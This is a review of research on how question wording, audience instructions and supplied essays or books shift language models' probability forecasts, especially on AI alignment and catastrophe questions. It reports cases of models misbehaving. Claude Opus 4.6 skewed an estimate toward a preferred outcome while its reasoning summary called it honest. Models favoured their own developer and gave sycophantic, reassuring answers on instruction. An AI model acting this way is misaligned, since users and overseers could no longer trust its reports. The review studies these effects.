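# Does giving a language model a text change its forecasts? Prompt and context sensitivity on AI alignment questions

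## Why give a model a text and ask for a probability

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question about the future with a probability. That probability depends on the model's training and on its prompt, which is everything the model receives before it replies. To measure how much a text changes the answer, a researcher can ask the same question twice. The researcher first asks for the probability that scientists will solve AI alignment before 2040, then starts a new conversation with the same model and settings, pastes in an essay about alignment, and repeats the question word for word. Suppose the model answers 0.30 without the essay and 0.40 with it. Each answer is a forecast, meaning a probability between 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no question. The essay is the source text, and the shift is the forecast with the essay minus the forecast without it,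 here +0.10.

A change of ten percentage points can be small or large, depending on the starting probability. Researchers therefore also measure shifts in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). *BASIL* (2025), a method for assessing how far models defer to users, does this. A rise from 0.30 to 0.40 is a shift of 0.44 in log-odds, while a rise from 0.02 to 0.12 is a shift of 1.90, more than four times as large, because it takes much stronger evidence to justify.

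Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, including when the systems become more capable than the people who check them. Public debate more often focuses on p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains as a person's best guess at how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. The probability of misalignment can differ from p(doom), because a misaligned system might never do lasting harm and people could use an obedient one to cause a catastrophe.

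Human estimates of p(doom) vary widely. Axios puts the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, and reports Hinton's comment that such figures are gut feeling. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for producing such a number and no history of similar events to draw on. What people have read also seems to affect their estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a finding by Field that experts disagree partly because their exposure to the main arguments of AI safety differs.

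Language models are appealing forecasters because they are fast, cheap and good at short-range questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that was far from statistically significant. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its ForecastBench test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one AI system took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040, a question that would have taken human specialists weeks.

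It is much less clear whether that skill extends to questions about alignment. When the same author asked two systems about a US–China treaty to slow AI, they answered 1% and 2.2%, but the author set both numbers aside because the question was too far from anything the systems had a track record on. Models also agree with one another more than the evidence warrants. Kauk asked 241 models the extinction question, and their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models referred to sources such as surveys, experts and forecasters in 18% of their explanations, so the common answer probably reflects published human opinion. Giving models a text is one way to test whether an argument can change that answer.

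### How to obtain a forecast

The simplest way to get a forecast from a model is to ask for a number. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) includes a complete prompt for this. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert forecaster and gives it the question, today's date, the closing date and the resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding later whether the answer was yes. The model must write a rationale and then a number between 0 and 1. If it can't otherwise answer, it must use the base rate, which is how often similar events happen. For alignment questions, the criteria are the hard part, because unless the prompt defines "solved", an essay can change the forecast merely by changing what the word means.

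The numbers models state are coarse. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), 92% of the confidence figures that models stated fell on five values. If a model's forecasts are similarly coarse, it might give 0.30 with and without the essay even though the essay had some effect, or its forecast might move a whole step when the effect was tiny.

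The alternative is to calculate the forecast from the probabilities the model assigns to possible replies. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. If it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.24 and "No" 0.56 as the next word, the forecast is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.56) = 0.30. This is approximate, because a model can phrase either answer in many ways. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes an exact version, which adds up the probabilities of all complete responses that name each outcome.

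The probability a model states and the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer are different measurements, so researchers can't switch between them during a test. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the token probabilities of an answer explained only 4.9% of the variance in the confidence that the model stated for it. Token probabilities also depend heavily on the surrounding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to factual questions and scored the same answers after different prompts. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The wording of the instruction accounted for most of the change in how the two measures compared. Kim and Kang studied confidence in facts, but the same problem applies to testing the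 effect of a source text. The instructions have to be identical with and without the text, and even then the text itself changes what comes before the answer.

A single reply is also unreliable. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt yields different numbers on different runs. Kauk found a reliability of 0.54 for a single run and 0.85 for the mean of five, where 1 would mean that all the variation in the answers came from lasting differences between models and settings. A shift is the difference between two such answers, so it includes the noise of both.

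When models were given no text, reasoning in writing before answering made little difference to the best estimates Kauk collected. It did widen the stated uncertainty. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper end of the models' 90% interval was 1.5 percentage points lower without reasoning and 2.7 points higher at the maximum setting. Reasoning could have a larger effect on how far an essay shifts a forecast, because a long essay gives a model more to reason about than a one-line question.

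### Scoring a forecast

A resolved question, such as who won last year's election, has a known answer. A contested question has no known answer, and informed people disagree widely about it. The question about alignment before 2040 is contested. The question about colds is neither resolved nor contested, because it will stay open until 2040 but the forecasts for it roughly agree. The first AI system gave it 7%, a second gave it 8.8%, and a human forecaster gave it 5–10%.

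A forecast can be scored only after its question resolves. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.70 scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.50 always scores 0.25. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. For the forecast of 0.70, it is −ln 0.70 = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln 0.30 = 1.20 if it doesn't. The two scores differ sharply on confident mistakes. If the forecast is 0.99 and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98, just under its maximum of 1, but the log loss is 4.61 and grows without limit as the forecast approaches 1.

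Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope in p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest when p = q.

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about 70% of the events it gives a probability of 0.70 happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast about alignment can't be called well or badly calibrated. A calibrated forecaster may still know very little. If 20% of the questions in a set resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 0.20 to every question is perfectly calibrated but can't tell any of the events apart.

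We can use these tools to grade the effect of a text when the question has resolved. If the essay moves a forecast from 0.30 to 0.40 and the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.36. If the event doesn't happen, the score worsens from 0.09 to 0.16. A contested question has no outcome y to put into the formula. We can still measure the shift, but we need another way to judge whether it was an improvement, and that judgment depends on why the forecast moved.

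### Three explanations of a shift

The text may have informed the model. It might report a result that appeared after the model's training ended, or make an argument the model would not have worked through unprompted, and a forecaster should respond to either. According to *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), a model behaves rationally when it revises its answer because of new evidence or a compelling argument, but yields to social pressure when it revises because the user sounds certain. This distinction is blurry in practice because, as *BASIL* argues, a person's stated belief can itself be evidence. If a well-informed researcher holds the view in an essay, that is some evidence for it even if the essay's arguments are weak.

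The text may instead have changed what the model attends to, without telling it anything new. Many well-known essays on alignment were probably already in the training data. Putting one in the prompt makes its considerations more prominent. After reading a list of failures, a model may base its forecast on failures, even though it could have recalled successes as easily. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) warns of prompts that emphasize some evidence or change how a model interprets its task. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Value Leakage*. They asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years and had the user mention a possible investment in one company. When the company was Google, some of the reasoning by Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted to Google's computing power, data and talent, though the question was about the whole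 industry.

The remaining possibility is compliance, in which the model infers from the essay which answer the user wants and gives it. Excessive deference of this kind is usually called sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested how much of it depends on the user. They took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong option, and varied who made the claim. Claims from apparently credible outside sources changed the models' answers far more often than claims from the user did. The user's false claim had about the same effect whether the models were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would.

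That is decent evidence against compliance as the main cause on factual questions, but it applies only partly to alignment. Shapira and colleagues used questions with correct answers and told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would count. A forecast about 2040 has no known answer yet, which leaves more room for a model to give people the answer they seem to want.

We can't tell from the size of a shift which of these explanations is right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a trustworthy source made the suggestion, including cases where the suggestion was right, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus adopted suggestions less often from both sources, so its lower rate with users doesn't show that its judgment is more independent. Similarly, a model may shift little after a good essay because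 it rarely changes its answers, or shift a lot after a bad one because it updates readily, which serves it well elsewhere.

A researcher also can't simply read the model's reasoning to find out. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them the answer would decide whether money went to a good or a bad cause. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would send the money to the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 worked its figure down from 54 million to 36 million, while a summary of its reasoning kept describing the estimate as honest.

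### The nearest published tests

No published controlled experiment appears to have asked models an alignment question with and without a source text and compared the forecasts, though several come close. Kauk asked a great many models a fitting question, but used a single prompt with no text and left variations of context to later work. An informal experiment asked GPT-4o about alignment before 2040, but varied only the audience for the answer.

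Other work also uses the two-condition design. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) gave small open models Metaculus questions alone and then with a news item, under identical instructions, and subtracted one forecast from the other. The prompts also changed the stated date from the day the question opened to the day the news appeared, so the measured shifts combine the effects of the news and of passing time. An alignment test can avoid this by stating the same date in both conditions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used much longer texts, of up to 80,000 words, but measured support for political positions, which gives no probability to score.

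Another experiment by Betley and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a persuasive text changes a model's forecast on a contested question about AI. The user shares a tweet by the AI critic Gary Marcus, who argues that language models are not the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and asks for the probability that some company will reach AGI with language models. Every version of the prompt contains the tweet, so the effect of Marcus's argument on the forecasts is unknown. Only the company tagged at the end of the tweet changes. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave forecasts more favourable to language models when the tag was Anthropic, their developer, so even an irrelevant name in a source text can change the forecast.

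## How question wording, role and audience move the number

Before adding an essay to a prompt, a researcher needs to know how much the forecast moves when the prompt changes but the evidence doesn't. A model might give a different number because the question is about failure instead of success, or because the prompt assigns the model a role or mentions who will read the answer.

### Telling the model to reassure its reader

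The informal GPT-4o experiment, which a forum user posted in April 2025, suggests these effects can be large on an alignment question. The user asked, "What is the probability that AI alignment will be solved before 2040?", and told the model to write out its reasoning and finish with a probability between 0% and 100%. The prompt ended by naming an audience, either a researcher or a policy-maker. In two of the four versions, it added that the model was trying to reassure that person. The user ran each version eight times in separate conversations.

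Instructing GPT-4o to reassure its audience raised the probability by nearly 30 percentage points, both for a researcher and for a policy-maker. Changing the audience barely changed the probability, although GPT-4o adapted its reasoning to the reader.

The user then picked the most common answer in each version and repeated the question several times in the same conversation. The forecasts drifted down where the prompt asked for reassurance and up where it didn't, so the gap narrowed. With the researcher as audience and no request for reassurance, GPT-4o also started backing its numbers with Bayesian calculations, which the user dismissed as "not real math". The user guessed that GPT-4o treated the repeated question as a sign that its first answer was unwelcome.

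This evidence is thin, consisting of 32 first answers from an old model, with no statistical test and no definition of "solved". Every version named an audience, so we don't know what GPT-4o would have answered without one, and no version asked it to alarm the reader. The gap is probably real, because it is large and appears with both audiences, but we shouldn't assume it would be 30 points in other models.

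The result is also unsurprising and a clear case of compliance, since a model that has to reassure someone can do so by giving a reassuring number. An essay can contain a similar cue without any explicit instruction, such as a closing plea not to despair.

Newer models seem to drift less as a conversation continues. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked three models' stated confidence over five turns. It barely changed for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly less confident, mainly on open-ended questions, where its average fell from about 87% to 78%. A forecast about alignment is more like those questions than the factual ones, on which all three models stayed close to 100%.

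Another turn of conversation can raise a model's confidence even when it adds no information. In a guessing game in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), the probability models gave to their own answer being correct rose by an average of 14.1 points after a useful hint and by 5.6 points after a hint that contained no information. This is a good reason to start a new conversation when asking for the forecast with the essay, because in the old one the second answer would reflect both the essay and the repeated question.

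### Prompts and accuracy

Studies of accuracy give a very different impression of how much prompts matter. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt only asked for a probability. Another 37 prompts added or changed an instruction, such as telling the model to start from the base rate, to imagine a debate, or to remember that the answer was very important to the user's career.

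The table shows results for the control and six of the other prompts. The last column is the change in Brier score from the control, so a negative number means better accuracy.

| Prompt | Mean forecast | Mean distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | 13.4 points | – |
| Frequency (in how many of 100 similar cases?) | 42.7% | 15.2 points | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | 42.8% | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
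| Step-by-step reasoning | 43.5% | 17.2 points | −0.011 |
| Superforecaster persona | 45.3% | 17.1 points | −0.001 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 points | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | 47.0% | 17.5 points | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only two prompts differed significantly from the control, and both made the forecasts worse. The Bayesian prompt told the model to start with a prior probability and update it on the details of the case. The other had it generate several answers and choose the best. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it. The Bayesian prompt also produced the most extreme forecasts of all 38, and the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes. Extreme forecasts can't be the whole explanation, though, because step-by-step reasoning also made forecasts more extreme without hurting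 accuracy.

A simpler analysis, which ignored differences in difficulty between questions and between models, found small but significant gains for the frequency and base-rate prompts and for one that asked the model to identify a general principle first. The researchers therefore ran a second study with 18 longer prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined the more promising instructions, and others came from earlier research or from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt writers. No prompt improved accuracy significantly. One written by superforecasters (people with exceptionally good forecasting records) made it worse by 0.023. That prompt asked the model for the odds of the event, then for new odds assuming each of two or three related statements was true, and then for a final figure.

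These results matter for the design of an alignment test because an instruction like "update your prior in light of the essay", which would be natural to include, made forecasts worse when there was no essay.

Giving the model an expert role does little to improve accuracy. The superforecaster persona in the table made almost no difference, and *Prompting for Policy* (2025) found no measurable advantage from adding persona descriptions to prompts for macroeconomic forecasts.

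Wilson got larger gains from some models by using a program to search for better prompts. The program tested prompts on a training set of questions, and Wilson then compared the best two with a control prompt on 230 other questions. A forecaster who always answers 50% would score 0, and the Metaculus community's own forecasts score 38.8, the maximum. One of the new prompts raised the score of the small model GPT-4.1 nano from −6.4 to 11.7. The larger GPT-4.1 improved from 15.0 to 21.5, though the error bars overlapped. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 20.3 with the control prompt and slightly lower with both new ones. The best prompts for GPT-4.1 helped o4-mini but not Claude Sonnet 4.

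The scores measure how close the model's forecasts are to the human crowd's and don't take the questions' outcomes into account. The crowd is a reasonable stand-in for the truth on ordinary questions but not on alignment, where a prompt tuned to improve these scores could just lead a model to repeat popular opinion.

Wilson's control prompt has a related problem. It reminds the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for most questions on a forecasting site, but it isn't neutral on alignment questions, where it favours a low probability both that researchers will solve alignment by 2040 and that AI will cause a catastrophe.

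Prompts don't seem to matter more for newer models than for older ones. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) had models including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 predict the results of economics experiments. Asking the models to consider relevant literature as a reference class did not systematically improve their accuracy, and neither did asking them to consider a mixture of scenarios.

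### Why forecasts can move while accuracy stays the same

A prompt that barely changes average accuracy may still have changed many of the forecasts. Suppose that a model gives probability p to events that happen with frequency q, and that a new prompt moves the forecast by d. The expected Brier score before the move is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Afterwards it is (p + d − q)² + q(1 − q), so the expected change is

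2d(p − q) + d².

The first term is negative if the forecast moves towards q and positive if it moves away. When a prompt moves some forecasts towards q and others away from it, the first terms largely cancel across a set of questions, leaving the average of d². For moves of 10 points, that average is 0.01, about the size of the non-significant differences in the table.

The data from Schoenegger and colleagues fit this pattern. One of their prompts asked for a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that breaks a problem into parts. In the simpler analysis, it changed the Brier score by an average of 0.004, but the standard deviation of the change was 0.153. A forecast that starts at 0.50 has to move by 13 to 19 percentage points for its score to change by 0.153. Random moves of that size would have worsened the score by about 0.02 on average, so some moves were probably improvements.

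Even the average forecast can shift without much effect on accuracy. In the second study, the mean forecast was 38.4% with the prompt that combined base rates with frequencies and 50% with the superforecasters' prompt on the same questions, but the two prompts' Brier scores differed by only about 0.027.

*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* therefore recommends checking which way a prompt moves a model's answers, as well as how well the model performs. Its experiments used small models and language tasks rather than forecasts, but the advice is still sound for alignment, where a researcher has one question or a handful of related ones, too few for the errors to cancel out.

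### Asking about success and asking about failure

A yes-or-no question has to name an outcome, so it can't be entirely neutral. We can ask for the probability that researchers will solve alignment before 2040 or for the probability that they won't. The two answers should add up to 1, but models' answers often don't.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, measured the discrepancy with 60 scenarios, such as a student who may or may not pass an exam. They asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. Their measure, called skew, is

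skew = P(success) − (1 − P(failure)).

If a model gives 0.60 to success and 0.50 to failure, its skew is +0.10, or 10 points of optimism. GPT-5.4's average skew was also 10 points. Fourteen of the models were optimistic, by up to 16.6 points, and the exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. If the same tendencies apply to alignment, GPT-5.4 will look more hopeful when the question is about success, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 will look more hopeful when it is about failure.

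Skew measures inconsistency, so a model with no skew can still be wrong. It is useful here because researchers can measure it without knowing the outcome. They can ask both versions of the alignment question with and without the essay, and check whether the essay moves the two answers by equal amounts in opposite directions.

When Cho and Koshiyama changed the subject of a scenario from "a person" to "you" or "your friend", the skew of the two models they tested changed by less than 2 points. A warning that AI systems tend to be too optimistic lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate by 3.6 points. Relevant facts had a much larger effect. Adding one sentence, for example about a founder's experience, could raise or lower the estimates, and the gap between the favourable and unfavourable versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

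The skew disappeared in every model when the scenario stated the base rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%. Models were inconsistent only when they had to estimate a probability themselves. Nobody can state a base rate for solving alignment, so the wording of a question about it probably matters more than it does for most questions in accuracy studies.

The position of the slant within a prompt matters too. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, tested nine open models on questions from law, finance and medicine, and added slanted wording at three levels:

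- At the root level, the question itself names a candidate answer, as in "Is the answer A?"
- At the propositional level, the question stays neutral but comes with a premise that favours A.
- At the global level, the prompt contains both the premise and the slanted question.

The slanted question swayed the models much more than the premise did. When the slant favoured a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 77% of the time with the premise alone, 34% with the slanted question alone and 39% with both. The gap was smaller in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 67%, 61% and 59% in the same three conditions.

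Putting an essay before an unchanged question resembles the propositional level. Rewriting the question as "Given these arguments, will researchers solve alignment?" moves the test towards the global level, and the new wording could change the forecast more than the essay does. But an essay is much longer than the premises in this benchmark and may be more persuasive.

In *Framing QA*, the models answered 52% to 61% of the individual yes-or-no questions correctly, but none got every version right for even a single case. That second result needs some caution because each case had more than 54 versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with its errors spread at random, would get every version of a case right only about 6% of the time. Kim and colleagues also had the models answer without reasoning first, and tested no model above 70 billion parameters. Their results are better evidence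 of where wording affects answers than of how badly current models would do.

Rewording a prompt can also change what a model recommends, even when the probability stays the same. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about medical, financial, career and legal decisions. Each prompt stated either the chance of a good outcome, such as 60%, or the equivalent chance of not getting it, 40%. Seven models recommended for or against the action, or answered "uncertain". The two wordings led to different recommendations in 32.4% of cases.

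Reversals between yes and no made up only 0.63% of cases. Most often, a model was uncertain when the prompt mentioned the chance of success but advised against the action when the prompt mentioned the chance of failure. Random variation explains little of this, since in a follow-up with three models, repeated runs of the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for runs with opposite wordings.

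Zhang and colleagues also found that stating both probabilities in the prompt lowered the rate of change from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Telling the models to work out the complementary probability themselves lowered it only to 22.8%. The closest equivalent for a forecast is a question that describes both outcomes in full, including what would count as alignment remaining unsolved. No one seems to have tested whether this makes forecasts about alignment more stable.

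The answer format also affects forecasts. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, compared asking for a single probability with asking for five candidate estimates and a weight for each. The second format made answers at the extreme ends of the scale less common in all 15 model configurations, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. This helps when measuring shifts, since a forecast already at 100% can't go any higher. But in most configurations, the weighted average also responded less to new information. Shifts measured with this format are therefore likely to be smaller, and they aren't comparable with shifts in single estimates.

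Jhang also presented the same information either as something "you learned" or as something "someone said". In 13 of the 15 configurations, the "you learned" wording moved the models' probabilities 2.0 to 8.9 points further in the expected direction. The sentence that introduces an essay can therefore affect the forecast, so it should stay the same for every text in a comparison.

### Two polls on AI catastrophe

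Two polls on the company Opper's website illustrate how far wording might move p(doom). Each asked 50 models about the probability of "catastrophic/existential/suffering risks" from advanced AI. The first told them to consider arguments for and against and to give a central estimate with a confidence interval. The site summarized the answers as 10% to 20%. The second told them to build their own mathematical model from first principles, to use no expert estimates, and to report whatever came out. Opper reported a median of 21% for this poll.

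The individual answers differ more than the summaries. DeepSeek V3.2 answered 10–20% in the first poll and 64% in the second, a shift of 2.3 in log-odds if we take 15% as its first answer. Grok 4 moved only from 10% to 12%. Answers in the second poll ranged from about 1% (GPT-5.5 pro) to 64% (DeepSeek V3.2).

Much of that range arises because most models split the catastrophe into a chain of events, estimated a probability for each, and multiplied them. DeepSeek R1 calculated 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 14%. Gemini 3.5 Flash calculated 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 43%. Their results differ by a factor of three, although no two corresponding estimates differ by more than a factor of two. The models also chose their own time horizons, from 30 years to a century, because neither question specified one.

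Some models adjusted their calculated figures before answering, although the question explicitly forbade this. Kimi K2.5 Fast calculated 58% and then cut it to 27% to allow for overlap between its factors. Grok 4 calculated 7.8% and raised it to 12%, citing unforeseen scenarios. Both adjustments moved the answer closer to the middle of the range, which suggests that a sense of a reasonable p(doom) still influenced the models even though the prompt had told them to ignore other people's estimates.

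These polls are only an illustration. They appear on a company's site, with one answer per model and no repeated runs, and the two summaries use different statistics. The second question introduced several instructions at once, requiring a calculation, ruling out expert opinion and prohibiting later adjustments. We therefore can't tell which of these instructions moved DeepSeek V3.2 from 15% to 64%, or whether the model would have given a very different number if asked either question again.

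## What happens to forecasts when a text is supplied

An essay, unlike a rewording of the question, can give a model a good reason to change its forecast. But models also change their answers after reading texts that give them no good reason to. Experiments with political books, online opinions and news articles show both effects, and suggest that how a text presents its evidence can matter more than whether the evidence is sound.

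### Books and political opinions

Geng and colleagues asked six models 51 questions about policies such as gun control, nuclear energy and free community college, and made each model choose between supporting and opposing the policy. They then gave the model a text of up to 80,000 words, told it to summarize the parts that captured the spirit of the document, and asked the 51 questions again with the text still in its context. Seven of the 14 texts were broadly conservative, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and seven were broadly progressive, including John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*.

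On average, supplying a text changed 27.2% of Grok 4's answers, 18.4% of Claude Sonnet 4's, 13.5% of GPT-5's, 13.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 12.2% of DeepSeek-V3.1's and 6.7% of GPT-OSS-120B's. GPT-5's results for the individual texts average only 10.4%, so the 13.5% figure may be too high.

Geng and colleagues also asked models to rate their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, which is closer to a forecast than a choice between two sides. After Grok 4 read *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy programme, its answers moved an average of 56 points from its original positions, compared with 16 points for GPT-5.

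Conservative texts changed more answers than progressive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 27% of its answers after the conservative texts and 9% after the progressive ones. Geng and colleagues note that the models already gave mostly progressive answers, so the conservative texts had more room to change their answers. The same probably applies to forecasts, so even a good essay may shift a model's forecast only slightly if it argues for what the model already believes.

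Some of the changes must be noise, but Geng and colleagues don't report how many answers changed when a model answered again without reading anything. In *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary on AIhub, Geng argues that statistical tests show the shifts are systematic. But the tests compared the share of changed answers with zero. That share can't be negative, so ordinary variation between runs would be enough to push it above zero.

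The difference between conservative and progressive texts is better evidence of a real effect. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its forecasts three times as often after conservative texts as after progressive ones. Even if every change after a progressive text was noise, the same rate of noise would explain only a third of the changes after conservative texts.

Models changed fewer answers when they did their own research. In this version, a research agent received only the title of each text and instructions to find and summarize web sources. GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its answers, and no model changed more than 10.8%. The agents mostly collected short excerpts, so the models read far less text, and the result doesn't show that models are harder to influence when they choose what to read. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers after debating another model, although that test used moral dilemmas and safety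 questions.

To study the effect of text length, Geng and colleagues gave four models the first 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of two conservative and two progressive texts. The shifts from the conservative texts generally kept growing as the models read more. The shifts from the progressive texts usually appeared early or not at all. These results may not be typical, because Geng and colleagues picked texts that had already produced observable shifts. A longer extract also contains more arguments, so the test can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

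Before answering again, each model summarized the main ideas of the text in its own words, which could have added to the shift. This makes the results harder to apply to forecasts. A forecasting test can leave out the summary and ask for the probability directly after the essay.

### Removing the relevant sentences

If a book changes a model's answer on gun control by giving it information about gun control, then removing the sentences on that subject should weaken the effect. Geng and colleagues tested this with Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, using six of the texts and ten of the policy questions. They found the 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences most similar to each question with an embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that similarity can be measured. They then gave the model either the text with those sentences blanked out or those sentences alone.

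The table shows how many of its answers Grok 4 changed after reading some of these versions.

| What Grok 4 read | Conservative texts | Progressive texts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 90% | 70% |
| Text without the 50 most similar sentences | 83% | 77% |
| Text without the 200 most similar sentences | 90% | 53% |
| Only the 50 most similar sentences | 90% | 70% |
| Only the 200 most similar sentences | 90% | 73% |

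Removing sentences had no consistent effect on either model. For DeepSeek-V3.1, removing 200 sentences lowered the share of changed answers from 17% to 7% with conservative texts but raised it from 10% to 28% with progressive ones. These percentages are rough because three texts and ten questions give only 30 answers, so a single answer shifts the result by more than three percentage points.

Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts came more from the broad framing of the texts than from specific information about each question. They also say that the selected sentences alone changed answers less than the whole text did. That is true of DeepSeek-V3.1, but Grok 4 changed just as many answers after reading only the top 50 sentences, and its shift also persisted when it read the text without them.

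This is evidence against the simplest account of how the text informed the model, in which the model finds a passage about the question and updates on it. The text could still have informed the model in other ways, because a passage can be relevant to a question without being worded like it. Burke's case for gradual change bears on many modern policies he never mentions, and an embedding model might not pick out the sentences that make that case. Likewise, an essay could change a forecast about alignment through a general argument about how institutions handle new technology.

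Long texts also contain repetition, so removing 200 sentences from an 80,000-word text would leave much of the argument intact. At 25 words per sentence, those sentences come to 5,000 words, or about 6% of the text.

The models may also have relied partly on what they already knew about the books. The reading prompt included each title, and a model that learned about *The Conservative Mind* in training could reconstruct some of its argument from the title alone. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the research agents also started from a title and produced smaller shifts. Repeating the test with only the title in the prompt would help settle the question, and the same check would be useful for any well-known essay on alignment.

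None of the 14 texts was politically neutral, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed after 80,000 words of neutral text.

### Passages that give no reason to change an answer

Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used much shorter passages, some of them neutral, in *Reading Too Much into Context*. They took opinions from Reddit on housing, energy and working arrangements, and asked five open models to choose between two options in each of 15 situations. The opinions contained no new facts about the situation. Replacing an opinion with an opposing one changed the probability of choosing an option by an average of 56 percentage points for housing, 40 for energy and 28 for work.

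A neutral passage about work also made the models 7.9 points more likely to prefer remote work. When that passage replaced an empty prompt as the baseline, neither the opinions for remote work nor those for office work had a statistically clear effect. On housing and energy, the opinions still moved the models in the expected direction.

In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, each question had a correct answer, so an opinion was not even weak evidence about which option was better. The models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, with all the prices and specifications in the prompt. The researchers then added reviews of features that weren't on the list, such as packaging. These reviews more than doubled the probability of choosing the wrong product.

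Praise for the wrong product raised its probability by 19.2 points, and criticism raised it by almost as much, 17.1 points. The models seem to have favoured the product because the review drew attention to it. If forecasts work the same way, a long essay attacking an optimistic scenario for alignment could lead a model to assign that scenario a higher probability.

Zheng and colleagues tested newer closed models only on everyday workplace decisions, such as whether to try a procedure on a small scale first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the less cautious option 41% of the time with no passage, 83% after an account of things going well, and less than 1% after an account of failures. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 50% to 0.5% after the account of failures. Some caution is reasonable after reading about failures, so these shifts aren't clearly mistakes, but they are very large for a single anecdote. The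 closed models answered without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to sway.

Qwen3-32B was the only model that Zheng and colleagues tested with thinking mode both on and off. Its answers shifted more in both directions with thinking on, although the increase was clear only for favourable accounts. Its written reasoning described the passage as limited evidence but still used it to justify the choice. Asking a model to reason before it forecasts may therefore not reduce the effect of an essay.

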